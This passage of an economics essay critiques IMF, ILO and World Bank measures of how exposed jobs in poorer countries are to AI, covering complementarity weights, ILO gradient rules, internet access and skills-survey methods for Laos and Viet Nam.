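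Later estimates for poorer countries are mostly lower. Demombynes and colleagues found high exposure for 12% of workers in low-income countries and 15% in lower-middle-income ones. They also used the AIOE, so the difference reflects different countries, more detailed occupation codes and the choice of cut-off rather than new evidence about AI. The IMF also counts Bangladesh, Kenya and Viet Nam as low-income, whereas the World Bank puts them in the lower-middle group, so the country groups don't match.

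*Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* makes a more basic revision by using country-specific scores. It finds that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries. This gap comes largely from differences in task content, whereas the gap in the IMF's figures comes from differences in the mix of jobs.

Expectations about timing have also changed. Cazzaniga and colleagues expected less immediate disruption in many poorer countries. In a 2026 study summarised by eTrade for all, the ILO and the World Bank warn that disruption in those countries may arrive before the productivity gains.

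### Would every society keep the human?

θ is closer to a measure of protection than of help. Cazzaniga and colleagues describe it as an occupation's likely "shielding" from displacement. A judge whom the law protects from replacement may still get little use out of AI, and θ does not measure whether the technology makes anyone more productive.

Even as a measure of protection, the IMF's index depends on American conditions. Pizzinelli and colleagues defend using American data by arguing that an occupation's essential activities change little between countries, and that occupation codes already reflect large differences in equipment. For example, a worker in a factory with few machines would be classed as a manufacturing labourer, not a machine operator. That is a fair point about machinery, but a doctor in a country with weak medical regulation has no separate code.

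O*NET's rating for the consequence of error reflects how serious an uncorrectable mistake would be, but not who would be held responsible for it. American hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because of licensing boards, insurers and malpractice lawyers. Where these have little power, a wrong diagnosis is just as dangerous to the patient, but the owner of a private clinic has less reason to pay a doctor to sign off on diagnoses.

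Training can differ too. Suppose the judge in the earlier example is a lay magistrate in another country, with a job-zone rating of 60 instead of 100 and a criticality of 60 instead of 90, because a higher court reviews most rulings. These two plausible changes would lower θ from 0.70 to 0.58 and raise the C-AIOE from 0.55 to 0.65. The judge would move from a clear case of "help" to the American median for θ, at the edge of "replacement".

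Pizzinelli and colleagues accept that societies may differ in their willingness to let algorithms drive vehicles or diagnose diseases, and that attitudes may change as AI becomes more accurate. They therefore tested a version of the formula with a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

C-AIOE = AIOE × [1 − w × (θ − 0.31)]

Setting w to 1 gives the original index, and setting it to 0 removes the effect of complementarity. With w at 0.5, the judge scores 0.72 and the clerk 0.86. When the IMF team applied 0.5 to all six countries, substantial gaps remained between the rich countries and most of the emerging ones. But varying the weight by country would be a more relevant test for poorer countries. Since a weight of 1 everywhere nearly closes the gap between Brazil and the US, a lower weight for Brazil alone could make Brazilians look more at risk of replacement than Americans.

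Cazzaniga and colleagues concede that AI medical consultations may be attractive in low-income countries because trained doctors are scarce. This weakens the assumption that society will insist on a human, but it does not mean doctors would lose their jobs. A program that handles consultations replaces nobody in a district without a doctor, and where there is a doctor, they will still have plenty of patients. The greater risk may be to people who have yet to train, if governments come to see the program as a reason to hire fewer doctors.

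Low wages, by contrast, make replacement less worthwhile, so some clerical jobs with low θ may last longer in poor countries than the index suggests. Pizzinelli and colleagues list the relative cost of labour and capital among the factors they leave out, along with internet infrastructure, new tasks and trade. Trade can remove the protection that low wages give, because a foreign client can replace call-centre workers in Manila with a program running in Texas.

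### Later use in Asia

The Philippines has a large outsourcing industry of this kind. Cucio and Hennig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, applied the IMF categories to the country's October 2022 labour force survey. They put 22% of workers in exposed jobs with high complementarity, 14% in exposed jobs with low complementarity and 64% in low-exposure jobs. These shares can miss a large economic risk because they count only workers. Outsourcing employs about 3% of the workforce, so it barely affects the shares, but its revenues equalled 7.4% of GDP in 2023.

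Cucio and Hennig did not adjust θ for the Philippines, although they thought an occupation's protection might be weaker there than in the US. They also cite evidence that some occupations in developing countries involve more routine work, and conclude that their risk estimates are probably conservative. Human Resources Online, a trade publication, reports nearly the opposite conclusion from research using skills surveys from 46 countries: workers in developing countries do fewer analytical tasks, so the standard indices overstate their exposure. Both could be right, because more routine work would lower θ and less analytical work would lower the AIOE. A Filipino accountant could therefore be less exposed than an American one but easier to replace in the tasks that are exposed.

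Some evidence suggests that the categories pick up a real difference in the United States. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared American regions by how often job adverts asked for new AI skills. Five years after those skills appeared, employment in exposed occupations with low complementarity was 3.6% lower in regions with more demand for those skills than in other regions. This is consistent with low θ marking the jobs AI replaces, although other differences between the regions could have contributed. It doesn't show that US values of θ would pick out the same jobs in Colombia or India.

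The World Bank (2025) used the same measure to divide exposed jobs in South Asia into complementary and substitutable ones. According to a later World Bank presentation (2026), AI adoption in the region has made experienced workers more productive and reduced the hiring of beginners. No occupation-level score can capture this difference, because junior and senior accountants, for example, have the same θ.

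## The ILO index and the exposed workers who are offline

The ILO's exposure index scores the tasks listed in ISCO-08. To distinguish jobs that AI could help with from jobs it could replace, the ILO uses the spread of task scores within an occupation, whereas the IMF used working conditions. ILO and World Bank economists have also combined the index with data on computer and internet access, since workers who are offline can't use a chatbot.

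### From GPT-4's opinion to a Polish survey

For the first version of the index, in 2023, ILO researchers had GPT-4 rate every task in ISCO-08 from 0 to 1. No task scored 1, which would have meant that a language model could do it with no human operator. The researchers reviewed GPT-4's justification for every score, checked that the scores stayed stable over time, and looked more closely at tasks that scored above 0.8.

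GPT-4 produced one set of scores for rich countries and another for poor ones. The two sets were so similar that *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) used the rich-country scores for all of Latin America. The similarity may be because the tasks really are alike, or because ISCO-08 has only one short description of each task for all countries.

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, rebuilt the index with NASK, a Polish state research institute. They worked in six steps:

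1. They took Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks in 2,541 occupations, and drew a sample of 2,861 tasks that represented nine broad groups of occupations.
2. In an online survey, 1,640 employed Poles each rated 35 tasks from their own broad group on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). After the team removed "don't know" answers and people who had given mostly those, 52,558 ratings remained, or about 18 per task.
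3. Labour market experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry, among others, reviewed 608 of the tasks and changed the scores they disagreed with.
4. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, compared the workers' and experts' scores and proposed a final score for each of the 608 tasks. They then adjusted the other 2,253 tasks in line with similar ones.
5. A language model scored the ISCO-08 tasks. Each prompt included 130 tasks with their final scores as examples: the 50 highest, the 50 lowest and the 30 closest in meaning to the new task.
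6. The authors reviewed 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than 25% since 2023, and settled the 64 most disputed ones in a group discussion.

The survey brought workers' knowledge of their own jobs into the index only to a limited extent. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar at work. A nurse, for example, might have rated a software developer's tasks because both count as "professionals". Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year.

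The experts corrected some of the stranger results. Survey respondents gave a welding task 0.43, the experts gave it 0.05, and the final score was 0.05. The score for drawing up a household budget rose from 0.37 to 0.64. The team chose experts for their knowledge of jobs, because technology specialists tend to overestimate what machines can do in real workplaces. Earlier forecasts for garment factories, for example, did not account for how hard it is to stitch soft fabric. However, people who know more about jobs than about AI may underestimate a technology that is improving quickly.

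As a check, the team also scored the Polish tasks and averaged the scores by ISCO-08 group. These averages correlated at 0.92 with the scores based on ISCO-08 tasks. The same system produced both sets using much the same examples, so the correlation is evidence that the scores are consistent, but not that they are right.

### Gradients: the mean and the spread

An occupation's place in the index depends on the mean of its task scores, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean.

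| Category | Rule | Example | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ at least 0.6, and μ − σ at least 0.5 | Payroll clerks | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to below 0.6 | Bank tellers | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to below 0.5, and μ + σ at least 0.5 | Shopkeepers | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Gradient 1 | μ below 0.4, and μ + σ at least 0.5 | Shop sales assistants | 0.38 | 0.16 |
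| Minimal exposure | μ + σ above 0.4 but below 0.5 | Managing directors | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Not exposed | everything else | Primary school teachers | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Shop assistants and managing directors have the same mean score, but only shop assistants count as exposed. Their scores vary more, so AI could probably do some of their tasks but very little of others. The ILO interprets this variation as potential for complementarity, where AI takes over the stock records, for example, and the assistant still serves the customers. Nearly all of a payroll clerk's tasks score high, which leaves little other work for the clerk. The 2025 paper likens gradient 1 to the ILO's older category of "augmentation" and gradient 4 to "automation". Later work by the ILO and the World Bank counts gradients 1 and 2 as augmentation and gradients 3 and 4 as automation.

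Some evidence supports this interpretation. Hampole and colleagues (2025) found in American data that demand for labour falls as the average exposure of workers' tasks rises, and rises as exposure becomes more uneven across tasks. But the people who scored tasks for the ILO judged only how far AI could automate each task, not whether it would make a worker better at anything, so complementarity is an inference from the pattern of scores. Gmyrek and colleagues themselves warn that efficiency gains could reduce the number of workers needed even where much of the job remains.

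The method also misses jobs in which AI could help evenly across tasks. Policy administration professionals have a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of only 0.06, which suggests that AI could assist with a fair part of almost everything they do. Yet they fall into "minimal exposure", below taxi drivers, whose mean is 0.28. The ILO describes gradient 3 as having "high task variability", but the rule doesn't test for it, so librarians are in gradient 3 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

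Because ISCO-08 lists so few tasks per occupation, a single task can decide the category. Suppose a taxi driver has five tasks, with invented scores: driving (0.10), loading luggage (0.05), looking after the car (0.10), planning routes (0.60) and keeping a log of fares (0.55). The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Their sum, 0.52, puts the driver in gradient 1. If drivers in another town haggle over each fare (0.05) instead of keeping a log, the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The sum is then 0.39, which makes the driver "not exposed". The real total for car, taxi and van drivers is 0.51, barely above the cut-off.

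### Why Poland?

Poland's classification lists about ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08, the labour ministry updates it regularly, and every Polish occupation belongs to an ISCO-08 group. Gmyrek and colleagues also argue that Poland falls between the richest countries and the emerging economies. They consider Poland representative of the upper limit of automation potential because its workplaces are well equipped and most people are online.

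Poland resembles poorer countries only slightly more than the United States does. The World Bank classes it as a high-income country, and internet access is more common there than in France or Japan. A Pole rating the survey task of recording delivered goods probably imagines a computer with a stock list, while a warehouse clerk in Niger may use a pen and a paper ledger, with which the generative AI of 2024 could do much less.

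The final scores in the published index are for ISCO-08's generic tasks, so Polish tasks don't enter it directly. But Polish opinions about how automatable 2,861 tasks are guide the scores for every country, so the ILO index is still a fixed score, although it avoids the errors of the American crosswalk. The team suggests applying its scoring system to other national classifications with detailed task lists. That would bring in local tasks, but the examples in the prompts would still reflect Polish views.

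### How quickly the scores age

Between 2023 and early 2025, the ILO's estimate of how many of the world's workers are in exposed occupations fell by about a quarter, even though AI models became far more capable.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of occupations | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Workers in the most automatable category | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Workers in other exposed categories | 29.2% | 20.5% |
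| All exposed workers | 31.5% | 23.8% |

Part of the fall came from lower scores for clerical tasks. In 2023 some of these, such as taking minutes and scheduling appointments, scored up to 0.9, but after two years of experience with chatbots, the team decided that people still had to do much of this work. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and several financial occupations because models could now handle images and sound and carry out some multi-step tasks.

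The spread of scores within occupations also shrank. Averaging about 18 opinions per task may have pulled extreme scores towards the middle, and a narrower spread takes some occupations out of gradients 1 and 2. The cut-offs changed too. In 2023, an occupation with a low mean counted as augmentation only if μ + σ was above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for gradient 1 in 2025. The fall from 31.5% to 23.8% therefore reflects changes in method and judgement as well as technology, so it is not evidence of a trend.

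Keeping the tasks and the method fixed and changing only the technology shows more clearly how exposure scores age. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) do this for the United States in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, revised in November 2026. They split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces and had three language models rate each piece for four stages of AI. The models rated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the work alone, and whether people keep an advantage. The exposure score is the average of these three ratings, with the last one reversed so that a greater human advantage means lower exposure.

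| Stage of AI | In wide use at work from | Mean exposure, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | – | 12 |
| Chatbots | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | January 2025 | 36 |
| Agents, which carry out longer jobs using software | January 2026 | 45 |

The share of tasks that score at least 50 rises from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. The three models give different estimates of how much agents add, so the exact level is uncertain, but they rank occupations in almost the same order.

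Dominski and Lee's earlier estimates showed a steep rise in exposure for customer service, which an old score can miss. The revised paper compares changes in exposure with American employment up to June 2026. For roughly every 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. Office work accounts for most of this decline, and customer service for a particularly large part of it. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that the decline came from fewer people entering them rather than from layoffs. Total employment in the exposed occupations did not clearly change. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, and the spread of remote work could account for up to half of it.

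In the ILO's 2025 index, clerks who answer questions in contact centres have a mean score of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A rise of 0.02 in the mean would move them from gradient 3 to gradient 4. The index describes the technology at the start of 2025, and the first widely available agents came out in May 2025, the month the ILO published the index. The introduction to the Polish survey described generative AI as a tool for writing, translating, reading text aloud, programming, and making or recognising images, but didn't mention software that could work through a customer's complaint from start to finish.

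The ILO also left out AI that isn't generative, such as systems that make predictions from data or inspect products in a factory. This keeps the index clear but omits much of the AI that matters in poorer countries. According to the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly use predictive AI, for example in early warning systems. Taxi drivers are in gradient 1, which the ILO associates with complementarity, but the index doesn't cover self-driving cars, the AI most likely to replace them.

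A score's age also affects comparisons between countries. In the American scores, exposure rises by 65 points for computer programmers and by 9 for dishwashers between the first stage and the fourth. Poorer countries have fewer programmers and office workers, so an up-to-date fixed score would probably show a wider gap between rich and poor countries than the ILO's does.

### Latin American workers without a computer

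Even up-to-date scores don't account for whether a worker can use the technology. Gmyrek and colleagues tried to account for this in Latin America and the Caribbean, using the 2023 scores. Across the region, between 26% and 38% of jobs were exposed, compared with 43% in high-income countries. Of all jobs in the region, 2% to 5% were in the automation category, 8% to 14% were in the augmentation category, and 14% to 21% were in a category the ILO called "the big unknown" because those jobs could be either automated or augmented.

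The researchers then estimated who used a computer at work. PIAAC, the international skills survey, asks about this, but the only Latin American countries it covered were Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru. So they used data from all the PIAAC countries to model how computer use depends on a worker's occupation, age, sex and education, and on the country's income and internet coverage. They then applied the model to household surveys from 16 Latin American countries. In their example, 23% of a group of workers have jobs that AI could augment, and 70% of the group use a computer. Multiplying the two gives 16% who could benefit now, which leaves 7% who could not.

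Across the region, nearly half of the jobs that AI could augment were held by people who did not use a computer at work. The ILO's announcement of the study, *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, puts the number at about 17 million. The problem was worse in poorer countries. It affected about 6.2% of women's jobs and about the same share of men's.

Computer use at work is a sensible measure because it concerns the job itself, but it has two weaknesses here. The four Latin American PIAAC surveys took place between about 2014 and 2017, and someone who had no computer at work then may well have a smartphone now. The model adjusts for newer national figures on income and internet coverage, but it assumes that their relationship to computer use hasn't changed.

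The other weakness is that not using a computer is different from not having access to one. Hairdressers and market sellers are among the largest groups of self-employed people whose jobs the study considers open to augmentation. A hairdresser may have no computer at work because cutting hair doesn't require one, and having one might not make her more productive. In some of the 17 million jobs, then, the main obstacle to using AI is that the work has little need for it, rather than that the worker lacks equipment.

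### From Latin America to 135 countries

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) used the 2025 index in *Disruption without Dividend?* to extend this work to 135 countries, not including China, with about two-thirds of the world's workers. For 50 countries, they had survey data on individual workers. Where a country had no detailed occupation codes, they used the exposure figures of a similar country, matched on its mix of broad occupations, income, internet use, region and population.

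About 32% of workers in high-income countries are in exposed occupations, compared with 15% in low-income countries. Most of this gap comes from gradients 3 and 4, the jobs that the paper associates with automation. These make up less than 3% of employment in low-income countries. In high-income countries they account for about 17% of women's jobs and 11% of men's, because women hold more of the clerical jobs. Gradients 1 and 2 are spread much more evenly across countries. These figures suggest that AI could help workers in poorer countries almost as much as those in richer ones while replacing few of them, but this assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country, which the paper disputes.

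The study then adds internet access, for 49 countries with 43% of the world's workers. The method has three parts:

1. **Measured access.** Surveys in about 30 countries record internet access. The Latin American and West African ones ask whether the household has it. PIAAC asks individuals about their use of digital devices outside work.
2. **Predicted access.** For the other 18 countries, a model predicts each worker's chance of having internet access from their age, sex, education, occupation and industry, and from national figures such as income, electricity access and mobile subscriptions. Where the researchers could check the predictions, 83% were correct.
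3. **Splitting the exposed workers.** The researchers multiply exposure by the chance of being online. If 20% of a group are in exposed jobs and each has a 60% chance of internet access, 12% count as exposed and online and 8% as exposed and offline.

In Mali, about 12% of workers are in exposed occupations, and only a tenth of those have internet access. So about 1.2% of Malian workers have both a job that AI could affect and the internet access to use it. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers are in exposed occupations, and all of them are online.

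Internet access within the same occupation can differ widely between countries. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, so the index gives them similar weight in both countries. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

Across the 49 countries, 441.8 million jobs are in gradients 1 and 2, where AI could assist workers, and 66.9 million of them, or 15%, are held by people without internet access. According to the paper, poorer countries will miss productivity gains in these jobs in the near term. The 15% share is much lower than the one for Latin America, where almost half of the workers whom AI could assist lacked a computer at work. Much of the difference probably arises because the 2026 study measured household internet access instead of computer use at work. In Chile, about 97% of people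 have internet access by the household measure, but many of them surely don't use a computer in their jobs. If the 2026 study had measured computer use at work, it would probably have found that workers in far more than 66.9 million jobs would miss these gains.

The predicted figures also strongly affect the total. India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Ethiopia are among the 18 countries without measured access, and none of the countries with measured access is in South Asia. The model's predictions for Indian shopkeepers, for example, are therefore based on data from Latin America, West Africa and rich countries. Its 83% success rate is weak evidence that such predictions are accurate, because it includes rich countries where almost everyone is online and a correct guess is easy. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap in low-income countries is probably larger than their estimate, since many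 of these countries lack good data.

### Would disruption come before the benefits?

The 2026 study's title refers to its most worrying claim, that in poorer countries most workers whose jobs AI could automate are already online, while many of those it could assist are not. Among graduates in low-income countries, for example, 13% are in jobs with a high automation risk, and 72% of these are online. The study concludes that disruption may arrive faster than productivity gains. It also warns of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI takes over office work before poorer countries have many office jobs. In richer countries, such work once gave women and young people a route to better jobs.

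The part about benefits is fairly convincing. A market seller without internet access can't ask a chatbot for help, although she might still gain indirectly, for instance if a supplier uses AI to deliver on time.

The part about disruption is weaker, because a worker's internet access at home is a poor guide to whether an employer will automate the job. A bank in Dakar can replace a clerk who has no internet at home, as long as the bank itself has computers and digital records. It might also keep a clerk who does have internet at home if software would cost more than her wages. Automation depends on the firm's equipment, costs and knowledge of the technology. The World Bank reports that firms give lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI, and these obstacles would slow automation as well as assistance.

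A worker's home connection could understate or overstate her access at work. A clerk may have a good connection at the office but none at home, which would make her job more open to automation than the study suggests. In finance and business services, nearly a third of exposed workers in low-income countries are offline by this measure, and it is hard to believe that so many of them work in offices without any connection.

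The contrast between the two groups also depends on which gradient each job is assigned to. A bank teller with internet access could lose her job to AI, but she could also use AI to answer customers' questions faster. The study treats her internet access as something that exposes her to replacement because her job is in gradient 3, and it treats the shopkeeper's as a way to become more productive because his is in gradient 2. If some clerical jobs in gradients 3 and 4 turn out to benefit from AI, connected workers in poor countries would experience both the disruption and the productivity gains.

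The study also has no data on when firms adopt AI or dismiss people. It combines a score from early 2025 with internet data from surveys of various years. The World Bank report's evidence so far goes against early disruption. It finds that ChatGPT displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than in low-income and middle-income ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. The World Bank does agree that the dividend will be small for now. At current levels of exposure and adoption, it expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries than in advanced economies.

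The bypass is harder to test because it concerns jobs that don't exist yet. Low-income countries could lose few of their current clerks and still suffer from it if their banks and ministries grow without hiring many new ones. Data on current employment and internet access wouldn't show this for some years.

### The World Bank's figures for 2026

The World Bank estimates that 4.5% of jobs in developing countries are at risk from AI, compared with 14.2% in advanced economies. The shares of jobs that AI could assist are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. The two figures for advanced economies add up to 33%, almost the same as the 32% that Gmyrek and colleagues found for high-income countries with the ILO index, so the World Bank's estimates probably use the same gradients or very similar ones.

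If so, the low figure for jobs at risk is the more reliable of the two for developing countries. It mostly reflects how few clerks, bank tellers and programmers they have, which household surveys record reasonably well. A local clerk may do different work from a Polish one, but where few people are clerks, even a large error in their score has little effect on the total.

The figure of 16.2% is much less certain, because it depends on large occupations that only just qualify as exposed. Under the ILO's rule, μ + σ has to reach 0.50. It is 0.51 for taxi drivers, 0.52 for market sellers, 0.53 for shopkeepers and 0.54 for shop assistants. In Guinea-Bissau, shop assistants and drivers alone make up 6.5% of all jobs. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 would remove all four occupations but keep many of the gradient 2 office jobs that are more common in rich countries, so the share of jobs that AI could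 assist would probably fall much further in developing countries than in advanced economies.

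## What workers in poorer countries say they do, and a first test in Laos and Viet Nam

Most exposure scores, like the ILO index, don't account for how tasks differ between countries. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 review by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, which found that very few of twelve exposure studies account for these differences. Skills surveys offer a way to do so.

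### What the surveys ask

The OECD runs PIAAC, the World Bank runs STEP, and CULS covers urban China. The sample sizes in this table come from *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (Lewandowski and Park, 2019).

| | PIAAC | STEP | CULS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 39 middle-income and high-income countries | 15 low-income and middle-income countries, nearly always towns only | Guangzhou, Shanghai, Fuzhou, Shenyang, Xi'an and Wuhan |
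| Ages | 16–65 | 15–64 | – |
| When | 2011–2017 and 2018–2023 | 2012–2016 | 2016 |
| People interviewed | 4,000 (Russia) to 26,000 (Canada) | 2,400 (Ukraine) to 4,000 (Macedonia) | 15,500 |

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Markets in Developing Countries* (Carbonero, Davies and colleagues, 2021) lists 44 of the STEP questions. Workers say whether they read anything on the job, even a note of a few sentences, and whether they read forms, bills, manuals and reports. They also say how often their work requires at least 30 minutes of thinking; the examples given are a mechanic working out what is wrong with a car and a dressmaker designing a new dress. Other questions cover whether they regularly lift 25 kilos or more, how physically demanding their work is on a scale from 1 to 10, and whether they use a computer for e-mail, spreadsheets or databases.

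Answers like these can give two people with the same job title different scores. A tailor who keeps accounts and e-mails customers will answer differently from one who only sews.

STEP's biggest gap for measuring AI exposure is that it leaves out nearly all rural areas, so it misses most farmers, whose scores matter most to the average in a poor country. Gmyrek and colleagues dropped skilled farm workers from both STEP and PIAAC for this reason. The STEP survey in Laos did include rural areas.

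The answers are also old, since STEP interviewers spoke to workers in Laos and Viet Nam in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Computer use rose and routine manual work declined across successive rounds of both surveys, so comparing recent PIAAC answers with STEP answers from 2012 probably makes the gap between rich and poor countries look wider than it is.

Most STEP questions allow only a yes or a no, while PIAAC records how often people do something. An accountant who reads reports all day and a security guard who reads one a week would both answer yes in STEP. On average, 38% of STEP respondents also have no answer to the reading questions, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC. Some of these people may have already said that they read nothing at work. If so, leaving them out overstates how much the workforce reads.

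### More routine work under the same job title

Economists first used these surveys to study routine work, meaning tasks that follow set steps, such as copying figures into a ledger or feeding a machine. Non-routine work includes analytical tasks, such as diagnosing a fault, and interpersonal tasks, such as managing staff.

Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, combined the PIAAC and STEP surveys and found that workers in developing countries do more routine work, both mental and manual, and less non-routine work. This is partly because more people there work in routine occupations, but the more important reason, according to the paper, is that the same occupation involves more routine work. For example, a bank in a poorer country might employ fewer analysts than one in a rich country, and those analysts might spend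 more of the day filling in standard forms. A score fixed for each occupation can reflect the smaller number of analysts but not the extra time they spend on forms.

Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalization*, reached a similar conclusion with data on workers in 47 countries. They measured "routine task intensity", which is higher when a job has more routine work relative to non-routine work, and found that it differs substantially between countries within the same occupation. Lewandowski and Park's earlier results show that the same occupation tends to be more routine in less developed countries.

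Survey answers can differ from O\*NET because the survey defines a task differently, even when people do the same work. In slides on *The global distribution of routine and non routine work*, Lewandowski criticises earlier studies for choosing their definitions rather arbitrarily. Lewandowski, Park and colleagues therefore built their measure to be consistent with O\*NET-based ones, which makes it more likely that the differences they found between countries are differences in work.

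In 2019, Lewandowski and Park attributed about 25% of the differences between countries to technology, 20% to globalisation and 20% to the supply of skills, which left about a third for other factors. The revised version of *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* again found that technology and skills matter most overall, especially in high-skilled occupations, while globalisation matters most in low-skilled ones.

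All these causes can change within a few years. If accountants in one country do more routine work because their firms have few computers, their tasks will change when the firms buy some. In an earlier, 2021 version of their paper, Caunedo and colleagues found signs that countries were converging in this way. Where the intensity of a given task was high at the start, it later declined. A country-specific score can therefore go out of date as the work changes, even if AI does not.

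It is less clear how doing more routine work affects exposure to AI. Gmyrek and colleagues think standard scores overstate exposure in developing countries because people there do less analytical work. That seems right where the routine work is manual, but more doubtful in offices, because language models are good at much routine paperwork.

### Predicting tasks from computer use

PIAAC and STEP record answers on different scales, so Caunedo and colleagues could not compare them directly. They used the questions about computer use at work, which have the same wording and scale in both surveys. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers to these questions are missing.

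Gmyrek and colleagues, who later adopted the method, describe how it works. They group 21 PIAAC questions into seven kinds of task: reading, creative thinking, personal interaction, guiding and coaching, structured or repetitive work, controlling machines, and working with the hands. For each kind, they use PIAAC to estimate a straight-line relationship with computer use:

task(i) = α + β × computer use(i)

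They then use α and β from PIAAC and each STEP worker's computer use to predict a score for each kind of task. In effect, the prediction replaces the worker's own answers about reading, thinking or lifting.

Suppose computer use is either 0 or 1, and that for reading, α is 0.2 and β is 0.5. Everyone in STEP who uses a computer at work then gets a reading score of 0.7, and everyone else gets 0.2, including both a notary who drafts deeds on a typewriter and a porter who carries sacks.

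All seven predictions for a STEP worker depend on a single measure of computer use. The finding that people in the STEP countries do less analytical work therefore restates the finding that they use computers less. Computer use may well be a good guide to their tasks, but the predictions are not separate evidence about those tasks.

The method also assumes that computer use goes with the same tasks in every occupation and country. People who work without a computer in rich countries are mostly cleaners, builders and others in manual jobs, but in poorer countries they may include many teachers, nurses and officials who read and solve problems on paper all day. If so, the method underestimates how much analytical work people in poorer countries do and overstates the gap with rich countries.

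To check their predictions, Caunedo and colleagues compared them with task measures built directly from the STEP answers, and the two correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the predictions put jobs in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap between countries. If every prediction for a STEP worker were half a point too low, the correlation would be the same.

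### From American activities to Lao and Vietnamese answers

Carbonero and colleagues used the STEP answers directly. As an example of how work differs between countries, they mention that craftspeople in Germany teach apprentices, while schoolteachers do this elsewhere.

Earlier work by Arntz and colleagues (2016) had adjusted Frey and Osborne's scores by estimating how they varied with workers' characteristics and tasks, and then predicting scores for workers in other countries. That method still started from one score per American occupation. Carbonero and colleagues wanted to start from smaller units of work, and they proceeded in five steps:

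1. **Take scores for American activities.** O\*NET breaks work down into 2,069 detailed activities. For Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), between seven and ten people had rated each activity by answering 23 questions about how suitable it was for machine learning. An activity scored higher if, for example, there was plenty of digital data to learn from and it required no physical dexterity.
2. **Compare meanings.** A language model called SBERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar two sentences are. The researchers used it to compare every activity with each of the 44 STEP questions. The question about reading anything at work was closest to "Receive information or instructions for performing work assignments" and furthest from "Drive passenger vehicles".
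3. **Score the questions.** Each STEP question gets the average score of all 2,069 activities, with more weight on those closest in meaning. The researchers then standardise the 44 results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. **Score the workers.** Each worker's answers become numbers between 0 and 1. The worker's score is the average score of the questions, weighted by these answers.
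5. **Score the occupations.** The researchers average the answers of everyone in an occupation and repeat the calculation. They also work out how widely the question scores vary within the occupation.

The third and fourth steps use the same kind of formula:

score(question) = Σ [similarity × score(activity)] ÷ Σ similarity

score(worker) = Σ [answer × score(question)] ÷ Σ answer

Words with two meanings could cause false matches in the second step, such as "forms" in "Prepare forms or applications" and "Position construction forms or molds". The researchers therefore also compared each question with the broad category that O\*NET assigns to the activity, such as recording information or moving objects, and averaged the two similarities.

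The next table applies the fourth step to two shop workers, using only five of the 44 questions. The question scores are from Carbonero and colleagues' published version (2023), but the answers are invented.

| Question | Score | Worker in a city shop | Worker in a village shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates prices or costs | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads bills or financial statements | 1.07 | 1 | 0 |
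| Fills out bills or forms | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Deals with customers or the public | −0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Does physically demanding work | −2.00 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Worker's score** | | **0.33** | **−0.33** |

The city worker's weighted scores add up to 1.40 and the answers to 4.2. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.33. The village worker's sums are −0.87 and 2.6, which gives −0.33. A fixed score would have been the same for both.

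If these two were the only shop workers in the survey, the occupation's score would be 0.08, because the fifth step divides the combined total of 0.53 by the combined answers of 6.8. This is higher than the simple average of their two scores, which is about zero, because the city worker said yes to more questions and so counts for more. This weighting may help explain why the average Lao worker scores −0.619, below the range of −0.147 to −0.570 for the main farming occupations, even though the paper describes those occupations as low-scoring.

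With all 44 questions, shop salespeople in urban Viet Nam score 0.075. Street and market sellers there score −0.048, and finance professionals 0.201.

### The gap between Laos and urban Viet Nam

A score of 0 corresponds to the average STEP question, not the average worker, so scores below 0 mean that people mostly do activities less suitable for machine learning than the one covered by the average question.

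| Average score | Laos | Urban Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.619 | −0.398 |
| Men | −0.609 | −0.408 |
| Women | −0.625 | −0.391 |
| Under 25 | −0.704 | −0.431 |
| Aged 25–34 | −0.572 | −0.281 |
| Aged 55–65 | −0.676 | −0.471 |

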